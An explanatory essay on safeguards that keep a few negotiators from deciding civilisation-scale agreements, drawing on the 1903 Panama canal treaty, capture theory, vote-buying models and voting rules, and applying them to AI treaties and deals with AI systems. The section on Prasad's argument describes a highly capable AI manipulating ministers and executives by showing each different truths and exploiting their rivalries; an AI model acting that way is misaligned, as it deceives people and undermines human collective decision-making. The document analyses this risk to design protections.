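# Safeguards for civilisation-scale agreements: how to keep a few intermediaries from deciding for everyone

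## What these safeguards are and what they protect against

A treaty, a bargain between a government and a company, or a deal with an AI system can bind millions of people, but usually only a handful negotiate the terms. Safeguards for such agreements are rules about who may negotiate, what negotiators must disclose, who checks their work and what record they leave. They are meant to stop a few intermediaries from deciding the outcome by themselves.

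### The Panama Canal treaty of 1903

On 18 November 1903 the United States signed a canal treaty with the Republic of Panama, a state it had recognised twelve days earlier. Philippe Bunau-Varilla, a French engineer who had worked on the failed French canal in the 1880s, signed for Panama. According to Country Studies' *The 1903 Treaty and Qualified Independence*, a Library of Congress history, he had not lived there for seventeen years and never went back.

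Bunau-Varilla had in effect bought his post as the new government's minister in Washington, according to American Heritage's *The Strange Affair Of The Taking Of The Panama Canal Zone* (2026). Manuel Amador, a leader of the movement to break away from Colombia, had come to New York looking for money and American backing. Bunau-Varilla promised him $100,000, which they reckoned was enough to bribe the Colombian garrison. In return, the new government had to make Bunau-Varilla's appointment its first act. Amador objected but gave in.

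After the revolt, Panama sent Amador and Federico Boyd to Washington with instructions for its envoy, Bunau-Varilla, who set out to finish the treaty before they arrived. John Hay, the American secretary of state, sent him a draft on Sunday 15 November. Bunau-Varilla rewrote it on Monday with an American lawyer, delivered it on Tuesday and signed on Wednesday evening, while the two delegates were on a train from New York. He met them on the platform with the news and, by his account, Amador nearly fainted. Panama did not get the canal until 1999, under treaties that the US Senate approved in 1978, according to the U.S. Capitol Visitor Center.

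Historians differ on why he did it. American Heritage describes him as obsessed with the canal and the honour of France. Country Studies describes him as a representative of the French canal company, which sold its rights to the United States for $40 million, four times the lump sum that Panama received. A reference entry, *Hay–Bunau-Varilla Treaty*, calls him a canal investor. On any of these readings, he cared more about getting a treaty that the US Senate would pass than about getting good terms for Panama.

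### The vocabulary

A *civilisation-scale agreement* binds or reshapes the lives of very large populations, most of whom take no part in making it. Panama's treaty is a small-scale example because the country was small, but it lasted for generations.

The *principal* is the person or body on whose behalf a negotiator acts. In 1903 the principal was the people of Panama, with the provisional government acting for them. An *intermediary* is anyone who stands between the principals and the other side, including interpreters, advisers, chairs and secretariats as well as envoys. The *counterpart* is the other side in the negotiation, whether human or AI. A *beneficiary* gains from particular terms beyond what the principals gain in general, as the French company did. The term does not imply dishonesty.

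A *mandate* is the written authority that specifies what a negotiator may offer, accept and sign. The closest legal document is "full powers", which the Vienna Convention on the Law of Treaties, as printed in the Dutch official gazette Officiële Bekendmakingen (1972), defines as a document from a state's competent authority designating who represents it. A good mandate specifies what that person may concede, which full powers need not do.

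*Ratification* is the step in which a legislature, electorate or other body approves a signed text and so makes it binding. The Convention uses the word more narrowly, for the act by which a state declares to other states that it consents to be bound.

### Five stages, and what an intermediary can decide at each

Large agreements pass through a mandate, talks, drafting, review and ratification. These stages overlap in practice, and a determined negotiator can skip some of them.

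At the **mandate** stage, the hidden decisions are about who goes and with what limits. Bunau-Varilla had a title but no instructions, because Amador and Boyd were still bringing them. A Panamanian opinion column, Panamá América's *Firma y ratificación del Tratado Hay-Bunau Varilla*, claims that the delegates also had his credentials, so his ceremonial presentation of them to President Theodore Roosevelt was a pretence. Yet according to the preamble of the *Isthmian Canal Convention* (1903), he and his American counterpart examined each other's full powers and found them "in good and due form". An envoy's counterpart is best placed to check the envoy's authority, but may have every reason not to look closely. Modern treaty law offers a partial remedy. Under Article 8 of the Vienna Convention, which the University of Michigan Law School reproduces, an unauthorised person's act has no legal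 effect unless the state later confirms it, though a government under pressure may well do so.

During the **talks** an intermediary chooses which issues to raise, which offers to report home and how fast to move, so principals who depend on that person's dispatches can be misled. Bunau-Varilla told Hay that he was now dealing with a Frenchman, and that the hair-splitting of Bogotá would return once this Frenchman left. Hay took the hint, and no Panamanian heard the exchange. Principals can also ignore honest reports. Two years earlier, Colombia's envoy in Washington, Carlos Martínez Silva, had warned his government that the Americans were losing patience. The government told him to go slowly and then sent him to a conference in Mexico. American Heritage suggests this was probably because it disliked what he wrote.

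**Drafting** gives an intermediary the most power with the least visibility. Hay's draft largely repeated an earlier treaty with Colombia, which offered a hundred-year lease on a strip ten kilometres wide. Bunau-Varilla widened the strip to ten miles, turned the lease into a grant in perpetuity, and gave the United States all the rights it would have "if it were the sovereign of the territory". He left the payment at $10 million down and $250,000 a year, so anyone who checked only the price would have seen no change. He conceded more than Hay's draft asked for because he thought the treaty had to be irresistible to the Senate.

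**Review** is the period in which someone other than the drafter reads the text before it binds anyone. In 1903 Hay went over the technical points with his specialists and members of the cabinet, but nobody in Panama's government read any of the text. An intermediary controls review by setting the schedule, and in this case three days were enough to prevent Panama's review.

The remaining step was ratification. Panama's government approved the treaty on 2 December, when it had no apparent alternative, according to Country Studies. U.S. State Department papers include a unanimous resolution on the treaty by the municipal council of Panama City, dated the following day. The constitutional convention that met early in 1904 took no separate action on the treaty, according to an official American report of that year in the GovInfo archive. Instead, one article of the new constitution ratified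 everything the provisional government had done since 3 November. The bodies that might have objected therefore voted either after the government had approved the treaty or on all of the government's acts at once.

A ratifying body may also be able only to accept or reject an agreement, not amend it. Washington took this position with Colombia in July 1903, when a State Department cable headed *Mr. May to Mr. Beaupré* (1903) instructed the US minister in Bogotá that the president would treat any amendment imposing new costs on the canal company "as voiding the negotiation". Colombia refused to ratify, and within months it had lost Panama. Some agreements never reach a vote. Under Article 12 of the Vienna Convention, in the text held by the Asian-African Legal Consultative Organization (AALCO), a representative's signature alone binds the state if the treaty provides for it or the negotiating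 states so intended.

A drafter's influence can outlast the vote. When a question arose about land for the expansion of Panama's towns, Bunau-Varilla, one of the treaty's two authors, wrote that Panama could not claim the land as a right, and based this on the authors' intentions.

### Content and formation

The *content* of an agreement is its terms. Its *formation* is how the parties came to agree to them, including who took part, what they knew, what they feared and whether they could have refused. People usually judge agreements by their content because they can read it, and so miss a good deal about how the agreements were formed.

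Suppose that a country would gain nothing without a deal and 100 units from the best deal its counterpart would sign. An honest negotiator secures 60. Another, who serves someone else, secures 20 and truthfully reports that this is better than nothing. A legislature that compares the text with the status quo would approve either deal. It can't see the missing 40 units in the text, because they come from offers that nobody made or relayed. The legislature may also rely on the negotiator to learn what was achievable.

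Harmful terms are easier to spot when there is an earlier agreement to compare them with. Anyone in Panama who compared the new treaty with the Colombian one could have seen the damage in an hour. Most early agreements on advanced AI will be the first of their kind, so they will have no predecessor to compare against.

The law of treaties already distinguishes how consent was obtained from whether the terms were good. Articles 49 and 50 of the Vienna Convention, also in AALCO's text, allow a state to withdraw its consent, whatever the terms, if another negotiating state obtained it by fraud or by corrupting the first state's representative. But both articles require misconduct by another negotiating state, so they may not cover an envoy who pursues a private passion or serves a company. Article 48, on error, gives no relief to a state whose own conduct contributed to the mistake, so a government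 that sends a careless envoy is largely responsible in law for what the envoy signs.

The writer Deep Prasad takes a much broader view of what makes an agreement illegitimate in *Covert Agreements and the Coming Sovereignty Shift* (2026). He holds that an agreement can be coherent, beneficial to both sides and voluntarily accepted, yet still illegitimate if one party covertly shaped the conditions under which the other decided. His tests include whether refusal was actually possible, whether alternatives remained, who controlled the evidence, and whether the weaker side would endorse the same terms later and after independent review.

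These are good questions, but they set a demanding standard. Panama in November 1903 depended on American warships for its existence, so it could hardly have refused any canal treaty, however scrupulous its envoy. Applied strictly, the test of refusal would void many agreements between strong and weak states, including some that the weak states were right to accept. Failing it is a better reason to scrutinise an agreement than to void it. The word "covertly" is a harder problem, because every negotiator tries to influence how the other side sees its options, and Prasad does not say where ordinary persuasion stops.

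### Prasad's argument and his list

In section 20 of the essay, Prasad argues for protections against intermediaries because a party much more capable than its human counterparts would not need to persuade a population. It could pick out a few people with authority, such as ministers, commanders, laboratory executives or religious leaders, and build an accurate picture of each person's ambitions, fears, rivalries and weakness for flattery or secrecy. It could then show them different truths and use their competition with one another to get what it wanted, without lying or making threats. These people might believe they were serving humanity while pursuing national advantage, a place in history or continued access. Prasad therefore concludes that no civilisation-scale agreement should rest on the judgement, memory or interpretation of a few privileged intermediaries.

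*Capture* happens when an intermediary serves someone other than the principals, whether because of payment, flattery, threats or manipulation. It can happen with an ordinary human counterpart, and even when the envoy is honest. Bunau-Varilla wrote afterwards that he had not doubted the Panamanians would be pleased with his treaty.

Prasad's list of required protections runs as follows, with closely related items together:

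- multi-party representation, so that no single person or faction speaks for everyone;
- separation of negotiators from beneficiaries;
- disclosure of conflicts and incentives;
- rotation of representatives;
- adversarial review, in which people look for ways the agreement could fail or be exploited, along with "red-teaming" of the negotiators and their institutions, meaning deliberate attempts to find how someone could manipulate them;
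- preserved raw transcripts and sensor records;
- a prohibition on exclusive personal access to the counterpart;
- review of both content and formation by ATLAS, a system of adjudication that Prasad proposes elsewhere in the essay.

Prasad offers no evidence that any of these safeguards works. The essay includes no experiments, historical comparisons or cost estimates. Alongside AI, he considers claims that officials have made secret agreements with non-human intelligences, and uses them as a "stress test" for institutions. He says these claims are unverified and that nobody should treat them as established. His argument about intermediaries does not depend on them, and most of the measures are familiar from ordinary public administration.

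Some of these measures would have helped Panama more than others in the 1903 canal treaty negotiations. Putting Amador and Boyd in the room, or forbidding Bunau-Varilla to meet Hay alone, would have changed the negotiations at once. An independent reader would have caught the grant in perpetuity. Disclosure would have added less, because Amador already knew that Bunau-Varilla was a canal enthusiast who had paid for his appointment. Rotation would have done nothing, because Bunau-Varilla needed only twelve days as envoy. None of the measures would have made up for Panama's lack of a navy, but Hay's own draft suggests that milder terms were available.

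### Where the question now arises

The most detailed draft so far of an agreement between states is *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (Scher, Abecassis and colleagues, 2025), from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, a research group that works on the dangers of advanced AI. The treaty would prohibit training AI models with more than a fixed amount of computation and put large collections of AI chips under monitoring, and it aims to cover the whole world. An Executive Council would govern the agreement, beginning with two members, the United States and China. Others could join, but Scher and colleagues want few parties to have a say in amendments so that the agreement can adapt quickly. That is a reasonable aim for a fast-moving technology, but limiting who can amend the agreement also gives very few parties power over everyone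 else's terms.

The US and China agreed in September 2026 to hold a "Super Intelligence Dialogue", Berkowitz (2026) reported in *U.S. and China agree to "super intelligence" dialogue amid AI tensions*. In November the public learned from a television interview with the US treasury secretary that the two presidents had agreed to keep humans involved in military decisions that use AI, according to AsiaOne's *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says* (2026).

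Bargains between states and AI companies have a different weak point, because a single owner may control the company. *Oligarchic sovereignty* (Atal, Taggart and colleagues, 2025) describes how a few technology billionaires use personal wealth and control of infrastructure, such as cloud computing and satellites, to exert unprecedented influence over states. The Vienna Convention applies only to treaties between states, so its rules on fraud and corruption do not cover a contract between a ministry and an AI company. Domestic law may cover it, but that law differs from country to country, and the government that made the deal also controls the law.

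The Convention also does not cover agreements between people and AI systems. Some safety researchers propose offering a model money or computing time in exchange for revealing that its aims conflict with its developers'. A few dozen people work on such deals and they all know one another, according to Transformer's *Making deals with AI sounds crazy. Is it?*, and it is still unclear whether a deal made in one chat would bind the same model in any other.

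## How a few intermediaries can determine an agreement

### The principal-agent problem

Economists call anyone who acts on another's behalf an *agent*, and whoever the agent represents a *principal*. A principal-agent problem arises when the agent knows more than the principals and also wants something different. A negotiator who knows more but shares the principals' aims will use that knowledge for them, and one with other aims can do little harm if the principals see everything that happens in the negotiations. Negotiators of large agreements usually know more than their principals and also have different aims. Yet most negotiation theory assumes that two principals deal with each other directly, a gap that *Negotiating on Behalf of Others* (Mnookin and Susskind, 1999) was written to fill.

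In the earlier example of the 100 units, the country's legislature would approve any deal that was better than none. A negotiator can get it to approve a deal that is worse than none by leading it to overestimate the harm of failed talks. Suppose the legislature believes that the country would lose 30 units if the talks collapsed, when in fact it would lose nothing. It will then approve a deal that leaves the country 20 units worse off.

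Principals can defend themselves by demanding reports, sending observers or rejecting the text, but each of these has drawbacks. Suppose an independent review would lose 5 units of value in time and goodwill, and would recover 40 units if the negotiator had been captured. The review is worth ordering if the legislature thinks the chance of capture is above one in eight. A negotiator who wants to avoid a review can lower that estimate by seeming trustworthy, or make the review more harmful by bringing the text home so late that any delay would endanger the deal.

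Delreux and Kerremans (2010) described this behaviour in the European Union, where the Commission or the government holding the presidency negotiates for the member states. Drawing on trade and environmental agreements, they argued that the negotiator has several ways to influence whether member states use their controls, and uses them to keep members from rejecting the result. A negotiator need not be corrupt to do this, since one who sincerely believes in the deal has the same reason to discourage scrutiny.

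The principals may also disagree with each other. In *Politics, transaction costs, and the design of regulatory institutions*, Estache and Martimort urge economists to treat a government as many bodies, each with its own constituency and regulatory tools. If three ministries disagree, a negotiator who answers to all of them can choose which one to please.

### Routes to capture

An outsider can capture a negotiator through payment, status, threats, selective information or control of the agenda.

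A job offer may work better than a bribe for influencing a regulator. *A Dynamic Theory of Regulatory Capture* (De Chiara and Schwarz, 2023) models a firm that can either pay a regulator secretly or offer the prospect of a well-paid job later. The firm may prefer the job because everyone can see that it hires lenient regulators, which makes its promise believable, whereas a secret bribe depends on trust because neither side can take the other to court. Moves from regulation to industry are common in some fields. *Cultural Capture and the Financial Crisis* (Kwak, 2014) reports that 148 former employees of American financial regulators registered as lobbyists between 2009 and mid-2010, though this figure does not show how many of them had been lenient.

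Status influences people even without payment. Kwak describes an experiment in which researchers named some participants "stars", supposedly for their results in a trivia quiz but in effect at random. The participants then played a game in which one person proposes how to split some money, and both get nothing if the other refuses. Stars received better offers. People also favour those they see as part of their own group. In 2010, staff from a new consumer protection agency visited a large American financial institution. An official from another regulator said "No, I'm one of you" to an executive there who had mistaken the official for one of the visitors.

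Threats can greatly reduce the bribe needed to influence an official. *'Plata o Plomo'*, a theory of political influence through bribes and punishment, takes its title from the Spanish for "silver or lead", the choice drug traffickers have given judges and police. An official who expects to lose 50 by refusing and gain 5 by agreeing is 55 better off agreeing, but the briber pays only 5. A threat that works costs the briber even less than the bribe, because it never has to be carried out.

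Intermediaries can influence a decision by supplying too much information as well as too little. American agencies must consider every submission they receive on a proposed rule, so interest groups can overwhelm them with complex material. Kwak reports that the legal scholar Wendy Wagner calls this "information capture". An agency may also depend on the firms it regulates for facts it cannot check. A delegation that has to ask AI companies what their own models can do is in much the same position.

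Whoever sets the order of votes can decide the outcome even when everyone votes honestly. For example, three delegates might have to choose between strict inspections, light inspections and no deal. The first ranks them in that order. The second prefers light inspections, then no deal, then strict inspections. The third prefers no deal, then strict inspections, and ranks light inspections last because they seem a sham. If the options are put to the vote two at a time, strict inspections beat light ones, light inspections beat no deal, and no deal beats strict inspections, each by two votes to one. A chair who wants light inspections can first put strict inspections against no deal, which wins, and then put no deal against light inspections. By changing the order, a chair can get either of the other results too, as long as the delegates vote honestly at each step.

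Outsiders often can't easily tell whether any of this has happened. In 1992 Barbara Smiley, a Californian, sued Citibank over late fees on her credit card. During the case, the federal regulator of national banks proposed a rule that classed late fees as interest. Under federal law, this meant that Citibank's fees were bound only by the rules of South Dakota, where its card business was based. The Supreme Court deferred to the regulator, and Citibank won. The regulator's rule looks like capture, but Kwak notes a respectable argument that banks may be able to offer cheaper credit if they need not follow fifty states' rules on fees. Kwak concludes that in most cases nobody will be able to prove that social influence decided the outcome. A safeguard that requires proof of capture will therefore rarely take effect.

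### What adding negotiators achieves

An obvious response is to send several negotiators and let them vote. Suppose, for illustration, that each of five negotiators has a 20% chance of being controlled by a captor, who needs three votes to pass a bad deal. If the five risks are independent, the chance of exactly three captures is 10 × 0.2³ × 0.8², or 5.12%. Four captures add 0.64% and five add 0.03%. The total is about 5.8%, less than a third of the risk with a single negotiator.

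The 5.8% figure depends on the five failing independently. If they always fail together, because they share one adviser or one source of intelligence, they are as easy to capture as one person and the risk is 20% again. If a single cause decides the outcome for all five half the time, and each faces a separate risk the other half, the captor succeeds in about 12.9% of cases, the average of 20% and 5.8%.

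| Captor's aim and the voting rule | Independent risks | Half the risk shared | All fail together |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pass a bad deal, one negotiator | 20% | 20% | 20% |
| Pass a bad deal, majority of three | 10.4% | 15.2% | 20% |
| Pass a bad deal, majority of five | 5.8% | 12.9% | 20% |
| Pass a bad deal, majority of nine | 2.0% | 11.0% | 20% |
| Pass a bad deal, all five must agree | 0.03% | 10.0% | 20% |
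| Block a good deal, all five must agree | 67.2% | 43.6% | 20% |

With half the risk shared, going from five negotiators to nine lowers the captor's chances by only two percentage points, and adding more members can never bring them below 10%. The figure depends on what "half" means. If one shared event compromises all five members 10% of the time, and separate causes raise each member's total risk to 20%, a majority of five fails about 11.0% of the time. Either way, most of the remaining risk comes from the shared cause, so adding one member with a different adviser may help more than adding four with the same adviser.

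Some ways of capturing intermediaries are more likely than others to make them fail together. A bribe or a threat usually reaches one person at a time, but a misleading briefing can mislead everyone who reads it, and a chair's choice of agenda affects the whole group. An AI system that could persuade every delegate by the same means would also make their failures more correlated.

Larger groups help only if each member is more likely than not to resist. A captor who succeeds with each person 60% of the time will capture a majority of five independent members 68% of the time, so the principals would do better with one negotiator. Requiring unanimity makes a bad deal very hard to pass when the risks are independent, but it also lets any one member block a good deal. A captor who only wants to block a deal needs just one of the five, and with a 20% chance of capturing each, gets at least one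 67% of the time (1 − 0.8⁵). For an agreement meant to restrain a dangerous technology, a blocked deal could be worse than a bad one.

### A bribe that costs almost nothing

So far each member's risk has been a fixed number, but a captor with money can choose the terms of the offer, and the right terms can make a committee cheaper to buy than a single official. *Bribing Voters* (Dal Bó, 2007) proves that an outsider who can reward decisive votes differently from other votes can control a committee at almost no cost.

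Suppose that five delegates vote by simple majority on a deal that would cost each of them 10. An outsider who wants the deal promises each delegate 11 for a yes vote that turns out to be decisive, and 0.1 for any other yes vote. What a delegate ends up with depends on the other four:

| Yes votes among the other four | Delegate votes no | Delegate votes yes |
|---|---|---|
| None or one: the deal fails anyway | 0 | 0.1 |
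| Two: the delegate decides | 0 | 1 |
| Three or four: the deal passes anyway | −10 | −9.9 |

Voting yes is better in every row, so each delegate votes yes whatever they expect the others to do. All five vote yes, so no single vote is decisive. The outsider honours every promise and pays 0.5 in total for a deal that costs the delegates 50. Buying one official who had sole power to decide and stood to lose the same 10 would have cost more than 10.

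Each delegate controls only a small part of the outcome and gives up that part for very little. Talking beforehand does not help, because a delegate who has promised to vote no still does better by voting yes. The result holds for committees of any size and for every voting rule except unanimity. Under unanimity, any delegate can block the deal, so the outsider in this example would have to pay all five delegates 11 each. Even with lower offers, the outsider would have to pay slightly more than the delegates' combined loss of 50.

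The proof depends on several assumptions. The working-paper version, *Bribing Voters* (Dal Bó, 2004), states them and then relaxes them. The outsider sees how everyone voted and can make each payment depend on all the votes. Members care about the outcome and the money, but not about how they vote. They can talk, but they cannot sign binding contracts with one another. The outsider keeps promises, and no rival makes counter-offers. A long-lived company with a reputation to protect might keep its promises. It is less realistic to assume that members don't care how they vote, since many delegates would hate to vote for a deal they thought harmful, even if their vote made no difference.

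A secret ballot removes the first assumption. An outsider who can't see individual votes can't tell whose vote was decisive and can pay only according to the result. To be confident of winning, the outsider must then make a majority want the deal to pass, which means promising three delegates slightly more than 10 each. This raises the price from 0.5 to about 30, a large improvement but still less than the 50 that the delegates lose between them, so an outsider who gains 40 from the deal would go ahead. Buying votes in an open ballot also costs about 30 if the outsider can offer only a flat sum for a yes vote and can't set a different payment for decisive votes.

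The ballot has to keep individual votes secret, though, and announcing a result of five to nil reveals them all. Dal Bó also found that an outsider can secure a unanimous yes with tiny bribes that depend only on the vote count. These schemes are complicated, and the outsider has to make the offers public, which would be a problem for anyone trying to buy a treaty.

Secrecy also hides a delegate's vote from the principals. Suppose that a delegate whom the public sees voting for a bad deal suffers a further loss, *s*, to their reputation or career. With open voting, the outsider can use the decisive-vote trick and cover this loss for all five delegates, at 5 × *s*, or compensate three of them in full, at 3 × (10 + *s*), whichever is cheaper. If *s* is 4, the outsider can win an open vote for 20. A secret ballot would raise the price to 42 if the principals responded to a bad deal by dismissing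 the whole delegation. Once *s* reaches 15, the two prices are equal, and open voting has the advantage that the principals can dismiss only those who voted for the deal.

Dal Bó therefore favours secrecy unless individual accountability is both strong and well informed. Well-informed accountability may be harder to achieve in technical negotiations, because voters who cannot judge whether a limit on computing power is too loose may punish the delegates who got it right.

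Another defence is to let delegates switch to unanimity before they vote on the deal. If they can make that choice by secret vote, the nearly free bribe stops working. But if the switch needs all five votes, the outsider can stop it by paying one delegate about 10 in compensation. If any single delegate can force the switch, the outsider can no longer buy a deal that harms the delegates more than it benefits the outsider. But every delegate then has a veto, which brings back the problem of blocking.

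Some real vote buyers may have understood part of this. *Collusion-Proof Vote Buying* discusses testimony about Jimmy Hoffa, the American union leader convicted of jury tampering, who seems to have tried to convince jurors that he had already bought the jury. A juror who believes the others have sold their votes will think their own is unlikely to matter and sell it for less. In the paper's model, bribing more members than a majority requires lowers the price of each vote, even without special payments for decisive votes. Dal Bó suggests that cheap capture may also explain why some American interest groups receive benefits worth roughly 10,000 times what they spend on politics. That is weaker evidence, since legislators may have granted many of those benefits for other reasons.

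### Dividing powers among supervisors

Dividing information among officials may make capture harder, even if adding voters does not reliably do so. *Separation of Regulators Against Collusive Behavior* (Laffont and Martimort, 1999) studies a government that relies on regulators to monitor a firm. The regulators may agree to hide what they find in return for a share of the firm's gains. The paper shows that splitting tasks and monitoring among several self-interested regulators can make such collusion easier to prevent.

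Suppose a company has broken two rules of an AI treaty. It gains 30 if both breaches stay hidden and 10 if only one does. An inspector who discovers both can demand up to 30 for silence, so the treaty's members would have to offer a reward of about 30 to make honest reporting worthwhile.

Each breach could instead go to a different inspector, with neither knowing what the other has found. Hiding the first breach is worth 20 to the company if the second also stays hidden, but only 10 if the second comes out. An inspector who wants a price the company will accept in either case can ask for at most 10. Rewards of 10 each are then enough to keep both inspectors honest, and the total reward falls from 30 to 20.

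The saving depends on the inspectors bargaining this cautiously, since one who is prepared to risk a refusal might demand more than 10. Laffont and Martimort's result has a similar condition, as it applies when regulators make offers that the firm accepts whatever its characteristics. If the two inspectors share what they know, they can act as one and ask for the full 30. Splitting a job between two offices therefore achieves little if both report to the same superior or read the same file.

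The model is about supervisors who report on a firm, not delegates who bargain over a text, but the approach also applies to some parts of a negotiation. One team could check the counterpart's claims about its capabilities while another checks the draft. The principals would lose some efficiency, because neither team would see how the facts and the wording fit together.

### How many people should have to agree

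Each of these defences also makes it harder to reach a decision. *A Generalized Economic Theory of Constitutions*, a chapter of James Buchanan and Gordon Tullock's *The Calculus of Consent* (1962), provides the standard way to weigh this difficulty against the protection gained. It considers a person choosing a group's voting rule before knowing which decisions will come up. As the number of people who must agree rises, that person faces less risk of harm from decisions made by others. This harm, called *external costs*, falls to zero under unanimity because nobody has to accept a decision that hurts them. *Decision-making costs*, the time and effort of reaching agreement, rise as more people must agree. The best rule is the one that minimises the sum of the two costs.

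Decision-making costs rise steeply as the number of members who must agree approaches the whole group. If three of five must agree and one makes exorbitant demands, the others can turn to someone else. If all five must agree, no one can be replaced, so each can hold out for most of the gains. The chapter *The Costs of Decision-Making* presents these costs as the only rational economic justification for accepting less than unanimity.

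Suppose each member of a five-person group expects harm of 14 from losing votes if decisions need three votes, 6 if they need four, and none if they need all five, while the burden of bargaining is 6, 12 and 40. The totals are 20, 18 and 40, so the group should require four votes. If the decisions could do five times as much harm, the totals would be 76, 42 and 40, and unanimity would be the best rule. Buchanan and Tullock likewise expect a rational person to insist on near-unanimity for decisions that could take away people's established rights. They treat a simple majority as just one possible rule among many. On their account, an agreement that could do severe and lasting damage should need broader consent than ordinary legislation.

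Buchanan and Tullock's argument works best when people do not know whether a rule will favour them. They accept that it has little relevance where one lasting coalition already holds a clear advantage, since the coalition's members have no economic reason to grant others an equal say. States that negotiate over advanced AI know who has the chips and the leading companies, so they are likely to argue for voting rules that suit their own positions.

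In this theory, unanimity protects a person because that person holds a veto. When delegates vote on other people's behalf, a population that a treaty will bind has a veto only through its delegate. If someone has captured that delegate, the population can suffer the full external cost of a unanimous decision, and the delegate's yes vote will look exactly like the population's consent.

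## Multi-party representation: who sits at the table and how they decide

Multi-party representation gives the people affected by an agreement, or delegates who answer to them, their own place in the negotiations. Organisers must decide who is affected, who may speak for them, how many seats each group gets, how votes are combined and how delegates report back. A mistake in any of these can leave the decision with a few people again.

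### From affected people to a vote

Negotiators can't easily list the people an agreement would affect, because the list depends on which terms they consider. Robert Goodin (2007), in *Enfranchising All Affected Interests, and Its Alternatives*, describes this problem as circular, because nobody can say whom a decision affects until someone has chosen the options, and that choice already affects people. Goodin concludes that the principle of giving a say to everyone affected, if read consistently, would give nearly everyone a say in nearly everything. A limit on AI training comes close to that extreme, because it would affect chip makers, AI companies, countries that hope to build their own models and everyone whom a dangerous system could harm. They can't all attend the negotiations, so they need delegates.

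Delegates then need a mandate that their opponents can't hand out or withdraw. In May 1996, Northern Ireland held an election to choose the parties for the talks that produced the Good Friday Agreement two years later. The ten most successful parties qualified, which let in two small parties with links to loyalist paramilitaries. A deal made without those parties might not have stopped the violence. The Northern Ireland Women's Coalition, only weeks old, also qualified with about 1% of the vote. If a host government had picked the delegates, it could have left out anyone it found awkward.

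Seats can be allocated by country, population or interest. With one seat per country, a country of 1 million people counts as much as one of 100 million. With seats in proportion to population, the larger country gets a hundred times as many. In *The Elementary Statistics of Majority Voting*, Lionel Penrose (1946) proposed a compromise in which each country's voting power is proportional to the square root of its population, so the larger country would have ten times the voting power of the smaller. One person's chance of casting the deciding vote in an electorate is roughly inversely proportional to the square root of its size, so this rule gives individuals in different countries about equal influence. The calculation assumes that voters decide independently of one another, which they don't in real electorates.

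The International Labour Organization has seated employers and workers alongside governments since 1919. Each member state sends two government delegates, one employers' delegate and one workers' delegate, and each votes separately. A workers' delegate can therefore vote against their own government. However, governments nominate the employers' and workers' delegates, and are supposed to do so in agreement with the main employers' groups and unions. Where unions are not free, the workers' delegate may in effect represent the government.

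How much power a seat carries depends on the voting rule. Members of the World Trade Organization (WTO) decide by consensus, meaning that no member present formally objects, so a country that can't afford to send someone to the meeting can't block anything. In Northern Ireland, a decision needed "sufficient consensus", meaning majority support among both unionists and nationalists as well as overall. Suppose that one bloc has 60 seats and the other 40. The larger bloc can decide alone under simple majority, while a single delegate can block any decision under unanimity. If a text needs a majority in each bloc, the larger bloc needs at least 21 votes from the smaller one. Someone who wants to block the deal by capturing delegates then needs 20 from the smaller bloc, which is much harder than capturing the one needed under unanimity.

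Reporting back keeps delegates accountable to the people who sent them. Delegates need to take drafts home while the text can still change, and the people at home need time to read them. A fixed interval, say thirty days, between the last draft and the vote would stop negotiators from using a deadline to avoid scrutiny. It would also give opponents time to organise, and make it harder for delegates to offer concessions that look bad in isolation.

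Many groups get something less than a seat:

| Form of participation | What it allows a group to do | How negotiators can get round it |
|---|---|---|
| Seat with a vote | Propose wording, trade concessions, vote | Settle the text in a smaller meeting |
| Observer status | Watch the talks and sometimes speak | Move the talks to a closed room |
| Consultation | Submit views before or during drafting | Accept the submissions and ignore them |
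| Veto over the final text | Reject the whole agreement | Present it late, or make rejection look disastrous |

Colombia's peace talks with the FARC guerrillas combined consultation with a veto. In 2014, sixty victims of the war travelled to Havana in five groups of twelve to address the negotiators. In October 2016, voters rejected the finished agreement by 50.2% to 49.8%. The vote forced the two sides to revise it, and within weeks they had adopted many of the No campaign's demands, though the original negotiators still chose which ones. Congress then approved the new version without another referendum.

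### Whether inclusion makes agreements last

*Anchoring the Peace* (Desirée Nilsson, 2012) studied 83 peace accords signed between 1989 and 2004. When an accord included civil society groups, such as churches, unions and human rights organisations, the risk of peace breaking down was 64% lower. The association was particularly strong in non-democratic countries.

Jana Krause, Werner Krause and Piia Bränfors (2018), in *Women's Participation in Peace Negotiations and the Durability of Peace*, found a similar pattern in 82 agreements from 42 armed conflicts between 1989 and 2011. Agreements with women among the signatories tended to last longer. They also contained more provisions for political reform, and the parties carried out more of them. Krause and colleagues suggest that women delegates' ties to women's groups outside the talks help explain this. But few agreements had women signatories.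 UN Women (2012), in *Women's Participation in Peace Negotiations*, found that women made up only 4% of signatories in a sample of 31 major peace processes.

These associations could arise even if inclusion had no effect. Suppose that 50 of 100 conflicts are easy to settle, with 20% of their accords failing, and 50 are hard, with 60% failing. Negotiators let civil society into 40 of the easy talks but only 10 of the hard ones. Of the 50 inclusive accords, 14 will fail (8 easy and 6 hard), compared with 26 of the other 50 (2 easy and 24 hard). The failure rate is 46% lower with inclusion only because more of the inclusive talks dealt with easy conflicts.

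Both studies address this with statistical controls that compare conflicts of similar length, intensity and type. These controls can't account for unmeasured factors, such as how tired of war the two sides already were. Leaders who have privately decided to make peace may also be more willing to let others observe the talks. Nilsson's 64% is therefore better read as the size of an association than as the effect a mediator would get by including more parties.

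Constitutions are a second source of evidence, with more detail on when participation matters. *When Talk Trumps Text* (Todd Eisenstadt, Carl LeVan and Tofigh Maboudi, 2015) examines all 138 new constitutions adopted in 118 countries between 1974 and 2011. The level of democracy rose afterwards in 62 cases and fell or stayed the same in 70. More public participation was associated with better results, and participation during drafting mattered much more than participation in debate or ratification. The paper concludes that a referendum is unlikely to make up for a closed drafting stage. Participation may still not be the cause, since rulers who already intend to share power are more likely to open the drafting. But such rulers would probably hold open referendums too, so their intentions explain the difference between stages less well than they explain the overall association.

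A randomised experiment avoids the problem, though on a tiny scale. In *Direct Democracy and Local Public Goods* (2010), Benjamin Olken randomly assigned 49 Indonesian villages to choose development projects either by direct vote or at a meeting of local representatives. The direct vote made villagers far more satisfied and more willing to contribute, but it barely changed which projects were chosen. In both groups, the proposals came from the same kind of neighbourhood meetings. Letting more people approve a list that someone else has drawn up may make the result more popular without changing it much. This is worrying for a safeguard against capture, because a captured negotiator would welcome that popularity.

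### Small groups inside large ones

A large conference can give every country a seat and still leave the drafting to a few of them. At the WTO, the director-general or a conference chair invites some 20 to 40 delegations to "Green Room" meetings, where they settle the hard points before taking the result to the full membership. Any member can still object, but a small country would then have to reject a finished package that all the large economies support.

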